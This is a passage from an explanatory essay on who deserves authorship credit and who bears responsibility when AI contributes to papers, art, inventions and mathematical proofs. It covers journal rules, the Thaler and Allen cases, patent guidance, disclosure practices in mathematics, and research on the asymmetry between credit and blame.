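The names at the top of a scientific paper show who deserves credit for it and who has to answer for its mistakes. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many medical journals follow, requires each author to:

1. contribute substantially to the study's design, or to collecting or interpreting its data;
2. help to write or revise the paper;
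3. approve the final version; and
4. agree to be accountable for the whole work, which includes helping to resolve questions about its accuracy.

A language model can arguably meet the first two criteria. It can also write "I approve this version", but nobody could hold it to that approval afterwards. The ICMJE therefore tells journals not to list chatbots as authors. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, takes the same position, and most publishers follow it, according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. COPE adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. A person therefore has to tell readers if, for example, the model's developer paid for the study.

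More autonomy doesn't weaken this argument. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, concludes that even agents that can carry out research independently can't be authors, because they can't be morally responsible for their contributions. The scientists who use them have to oversee them carefully, disclose what the agents did and answer questions about the research. On this view, an agent could supply every idea in a paper without being an author. The list of authors would then show who is responsible for the paper, and readers would have to check a disclosure statement to find out who had the ideas.

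### What American copyright law protects

In 2018, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and listed the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, as its author. The US Copyright Office refused, and Thaler sued. He lost *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2023 and again in March 2025, when a federal appeals court noted that much of the Copyright Act assumes a human author. For example, copyright usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death, and some rights can pass to the author's widow or widower. The case ended in March 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

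The ruling didn't decide how much a person has to do to be the author of something made with AI, because Thaler had told the Office that the machine made the picture by itself. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the appeals court would not consider this argument because he had raised it too late.

*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, which the U.S. Copyright Office published in January 2025, distinguishes AI that assists an author from AI that stands in for one. A filmmaker who uses AI to remove an unwanted object from a scene still has copyright in her film. Someone who only types a request for a picture generally has no copyright in the result.

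The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of a prompt for a photo of a cat in a robe, wearing glasses, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt didn't mention the cat's breed or pose, so the system supplied them, and it also added a human hand that nobody had requested. Copyright protects a particular expression of an idea rather than the idea itself, and the Office concluded that prompts mostly convey ideas. Revising a prompt many times doesn't strengthen the user's claim to copyright. The Office compares it to rolling dice again, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them.

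A person can still have copyright in their own contribution to a work made with AI, for instance by:

- giving the system a drawing of their own that remains recognisable in the result;
- selecting and arranging AI-generated material creatively, as the author of a comic book might do with pictures from an image generator; or
- changing the output in ways that are creative enough to qualify.

In the tool version of the grant report, the employee's wording would still be recognisable in the shortened paragraph, so she or her employer would probably have copyright in it. In the agent version, there might be no copyright in the text.

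### Is an image generator like a brush?

In 2022, Jason Allen won first prize and $300 in a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made with the image generator Midjourney. Cross recounts in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant* that Allen spent hours refining his prompt, then edited the picture and had it printed on canvas. Allen told the Copyright Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts. The Office asked him to exclude from his claim the parts that Midjourney had generated. He would not, so it refused to register the picture, and he sued in 2024.

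Allen's persistence may seem like that of a painter who keeps reworking a canvas. Some philosophers think an image generator deserves no more credit for a picture than a brush does for a painting. Cross explains that they see it as the latest in a series of inventions that reduced the physical work of making a picture. The camera obscura let artists trace a scene, and the photographic camera let them capture one by pressing a button.

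The usual objection is that Midjourney contributes more than a tool does. A photographer could in principle know exactly how a lens filter will change a photo, but someone who writes a prompt could not know exactly what picture will result. Young and Terrone (2024), in *Growing the Image*, consider the reply that watercolour is unpredictable too. They answer that a watercolour painter still decides where everything in the picture goes, and its size, shape and colour. Someone who asks Midjourney for a watercolour of a London street lets the system determine what the street looks like and who is on it.

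If Young and Terrone are right, a system that does more of the work can reduce the user's credit without deserving any itself. They imagine one person photographing wine as another pours it. Neither controls exactly how the wine splashes, but nobody would credit the wine for the photos. Young and Terrone also argue that co-authors need the same kind of agency, which resembles the philosophical objections to calling AI a partner in the full sense.

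Young and Terrone instead compare using Midjourney to gardening. A gardener chooses the seeds, prunes what grows and waits to see what happens. She can't determine the shape of every flower, but the garden can still express her taste. This describes Allen's 624 prompts well, but it wouldn't necessarily help him in court, because a gardener can deserve a prize for a garden without having copyright in it. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), a federal appeals court held that an artist had no copyright in a large wildflower garden he had designed, partly because most of what people see in a garden comes from nature, not the gardener's mind.

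The comparison also fits some ways of using an image generator better than others. Young and Terrone treat unpredictability as unavoidable, but many generators let users mark part of a picture and change only that part. The Copyright Office accepts that such features might, depending on the case, give a user enough control to be an author. Allen's critics and defenders may therefore need to know how he used Midjourney before judging how much credit he deserves.

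Cross describes work by Sofia Crespo, who used an image generator to depict endangered and extinct species. The results look very little like the real animals, even though the model was trained on millions of online images. Cross argues that such art explores how the model represents the world. On this view, the artist deserves credit mainly for designing that exploration rather than for the picture, and a more accurate picture might have made the work less interesting.

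### Whom do other people credit?

People are more willing to call a machine's work art than to call the machine an artist. Mikalonytė and Kneer (2022), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?*, asked 254 people about an abstract painting made by either a human or a robot. Participants were slightly less willing to call the painting art when the robot made it, by about a third of a standard deviation, but much less willing to call the robot an artist than the human, by 1.18 standard deviations. Describing an AI system as an agent can reduce the credit people give to the human artist, as in the experiment based on the *Edmond de Belamy* portrait.

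For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025) held an online art exhibition with 432 participants in the United States. Of these, 95 made pictures with the image generator DALL-E 3. The others judged the pictures, and about half of them had first made a picture of their own. The makers of the ten best pictures won $25 each. Participants rated how far they agreed that each party was an author (shown here on a scale from −3 to 3). They also chose who should have the right to use the picture commercially, and could choose more than one party.

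| | Average authorship rating | Chosen to hold commercial rights |
|---|---|---|
| Artists whose work trained the model | 0.58 | About 50% |
| The user | 0.51 | Over 60% |
| The AI model | 0.03 | About 19% |
| The company that developed the model | −0.48 | About 33% |

Unlike American law, most participants would give rights to people who had only written prompts. About half would also give rights to the artists whose work was in the training data, who ordinarily have none in a new picture unless it copies their work. These artists' high rating gives some support to Sarkar's complaint that the word "collaboration" hides the people whose work AI depends on. But the average ratings were only slightly positive, so participants did not feel strongly that anyone was the author.

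Creators rated the quality of their own pictures nearly two points higher out of ten than other people did. Yet they claimed 0.85 points less authorship of those pictures than other participants who had used the generator gave them. Lima and colleagues suggest that creators may have realised that authorship can bring liability as well as benefits, but they did not ask about this. Creators might instead have felt they had done little, since half of them made no more than two pictures before choosing one. But judges who had also made pictures gave other people more authorship than they gave themselves, so experience with the generator can't be the whole explanation.

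### When the inventor uses AI

A federal appeals court confirmed in 2022 that American patents require a human inventor, ruling against Stephen Thaler in *Thaler v. Vidal*. In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance on inventions that people make with AI. The guidance used the courts' test for joint inventors to determine whether a human had contributed significantly to each claim in the patent. This treated the AI somewhat like a co-inventor, although it could not be named as one.

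The Office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. Its new guidance treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases. An instrument can't be a joint inventor, so the test for joint inventors applies only when at least two people worked on the invention. Someone who works alone with AI has to meet the ordinary standard of "conception", which means forming in her own mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

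As with copyright, an AI system's label doesn't determine whether its user did enough to get credit. Even if the system is called an instrument, the user may not meet the conception standard for a patent. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and the system designs one and explains how to make it. The chemist had a goal, but it is doubtful that she conceived the molecule just by reading about it in the output. If she didn't, the molecule has no inventor and nobody can validly patent it.

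### Three ways to sign a proof

Mathematicians have had to decide quickly how to give credit, because AI now produces many important proofs. In April 2026, 4 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI. By August the share was 25 percent, and 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions by late November. Some of this rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI.

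Many papers still have no statement on whether AI was used. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read 152 preprints in two fields in mid-September. Authors reported using AI for the mathematics in 53 of them, and only for other purposes, such as language or typesetting, in 8. Six preprints stated that no AI was used, and 85 had no statement. De Bie wrote to all the authors, and several promised to add one. He recommends that authors specify which model they used, for which theorem or lemma, and whether they used it to explore ideas, prove something or review the work. A reader who finds a mistake would then know whether a model had produced that step.

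The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which thousands of mathematicians have signed, goes beyond disclosure by reserving both credit and responsibility for humans. Human authors alone must answer for the correctness of a paper's arguments and for its citations to earlier work. Some researchers already combine human authorship with generous acknowledgement of AI. Scientific American describes two preprints on quantum cryptography that different researchers submitted on the same day. Both had human authors and credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas of the proof.

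OpenAI signs its own papers as a company. Its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. According to *Authorship in the AI Age*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI explained that the whole company had achieved the result, and that naming only the people who prompted the model and checked the proof would be unfair to the rest. In August, OpenAI also argued in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof came about. The company still took responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

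*Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, reports that one of the Leiden Declaration's authors described this as taking "all responsibility and no credit" and called it clever and extremely political. The description is not quite right, because the company has its name on the paper and gets the publicity. The post also points out that the Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher of computer science, requires every author to be an identifiable human and does not currently permit collective authorship. OpenAI would have to name people to publish there.

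Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, according to Quanta. If Claude produced the proof, listing it as an author shows most clearly where the ideas came from, but Claude can't be held accountable for a mistake.

| Practice | Who gets credit as author | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Humans sign and disclose their use of AI | The human authors | The human authors |
| OpenAI signs as a company | OpenAI | OpenAI, though readers may not know whom to ask |
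| Anthropic lists Claude | Claude | Any human co-authors, or else Anthropic as the publisher |

Computers can now check many proofs step by step, which makes some errors less likely. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers when it had AI translate the classification of finite simple groups, a result that spans tens of thousands of pages, into a form that computers can check. But a proof checker doesn't check whether a paper gives earlier mathematicians enough credit. One of OpenAI's ten results concerned "non-sofic" groups. Scientific American reported that the company's initial announcement seemed to ignore important recent work by other people, although the paper included an attempt to credit them. Someone still has to correct such omissions, even when the proof is correct.

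Large physics experiments offer a precedent for deciding authorship by agreement. According to *mathematics is not rational really*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, a group at Stanford decided in 1988 that every physicist in the collaboration would be an author of its physics papers, and that its first paper should also include the engineers. Mathematicians could similarly agree to list AI systems as contributors. One reader of the blog suggests making AI a co-author without any responsibility, since the human authors already answer for everything. That would work if every paper had a human author, but it would change what "author" means to readers. A separate line naming the model and its contribution would give readers the same information without changing that meaning.

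### Less credit, but just as much blame?

Another of the blog's readers argues that whoever takes credit for a publication's strengths should also take blame for its faults. Porsdam Mann, Earp, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) question this link in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*. They argue that people who use AI to produce something good may deserve less credit than if they had made it themselves, because it took less effort and skill. But if the output is harmful, they may deserve full blame for using AI carelessly.

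Credit and blame often have different requirements, so the employee may deserve blame for a bad report that the agent wrote even if she can't take credit for an excellent one. A pharmacist gets no special praise for handing over the right pills, because that is the minimum people expect, but deserves blame for carelessly handing over the wrong ones, however little effort it took. Likewise, someone who signs a ghostwritten speech earns little credit for its style but must answer for any lies in it.

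The inconsistency comes mostly from comparing credit for one act, writing the report, with blame for another, failing to check it. The employee deserves little credit for the agent's elegant sentences and little blame for its choice of the wrong column, because she chose neither. She may deserve blame for letting it file the report unchecked, just as she would have deserved credit for checking the figures and correcting the 412.

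Experiments suggest that people judge credit and blame differently. In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, Earp and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave users more credit for a beneficial text if the model had learned from the user's earlier writing, but this mostly made no difference to how much they blamed users for a harmful text. People seem to give more credit when more of the user's own work goes into the result, while still expecting every user to avoid harm.

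Lima and colleagues cite research in which people gave creators more credit when AI assisted them than when another person did. In the loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, people also held an employee more responsible for a mistake when her partner was an AI rather than a person. Someone who uses AI may therefore get less credit than someone who works alone, but more credit and blame than someone who works with a colleague.

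The asymmetry becomes unfair when others hold people responsible for checks they can't do, since they also can't earn credit by catching errors. Even when the employee can check, her success is easy to overlook because the funder sees only a correct report. If the charity judges her by the errors she misses, it should also record the ones she catches.
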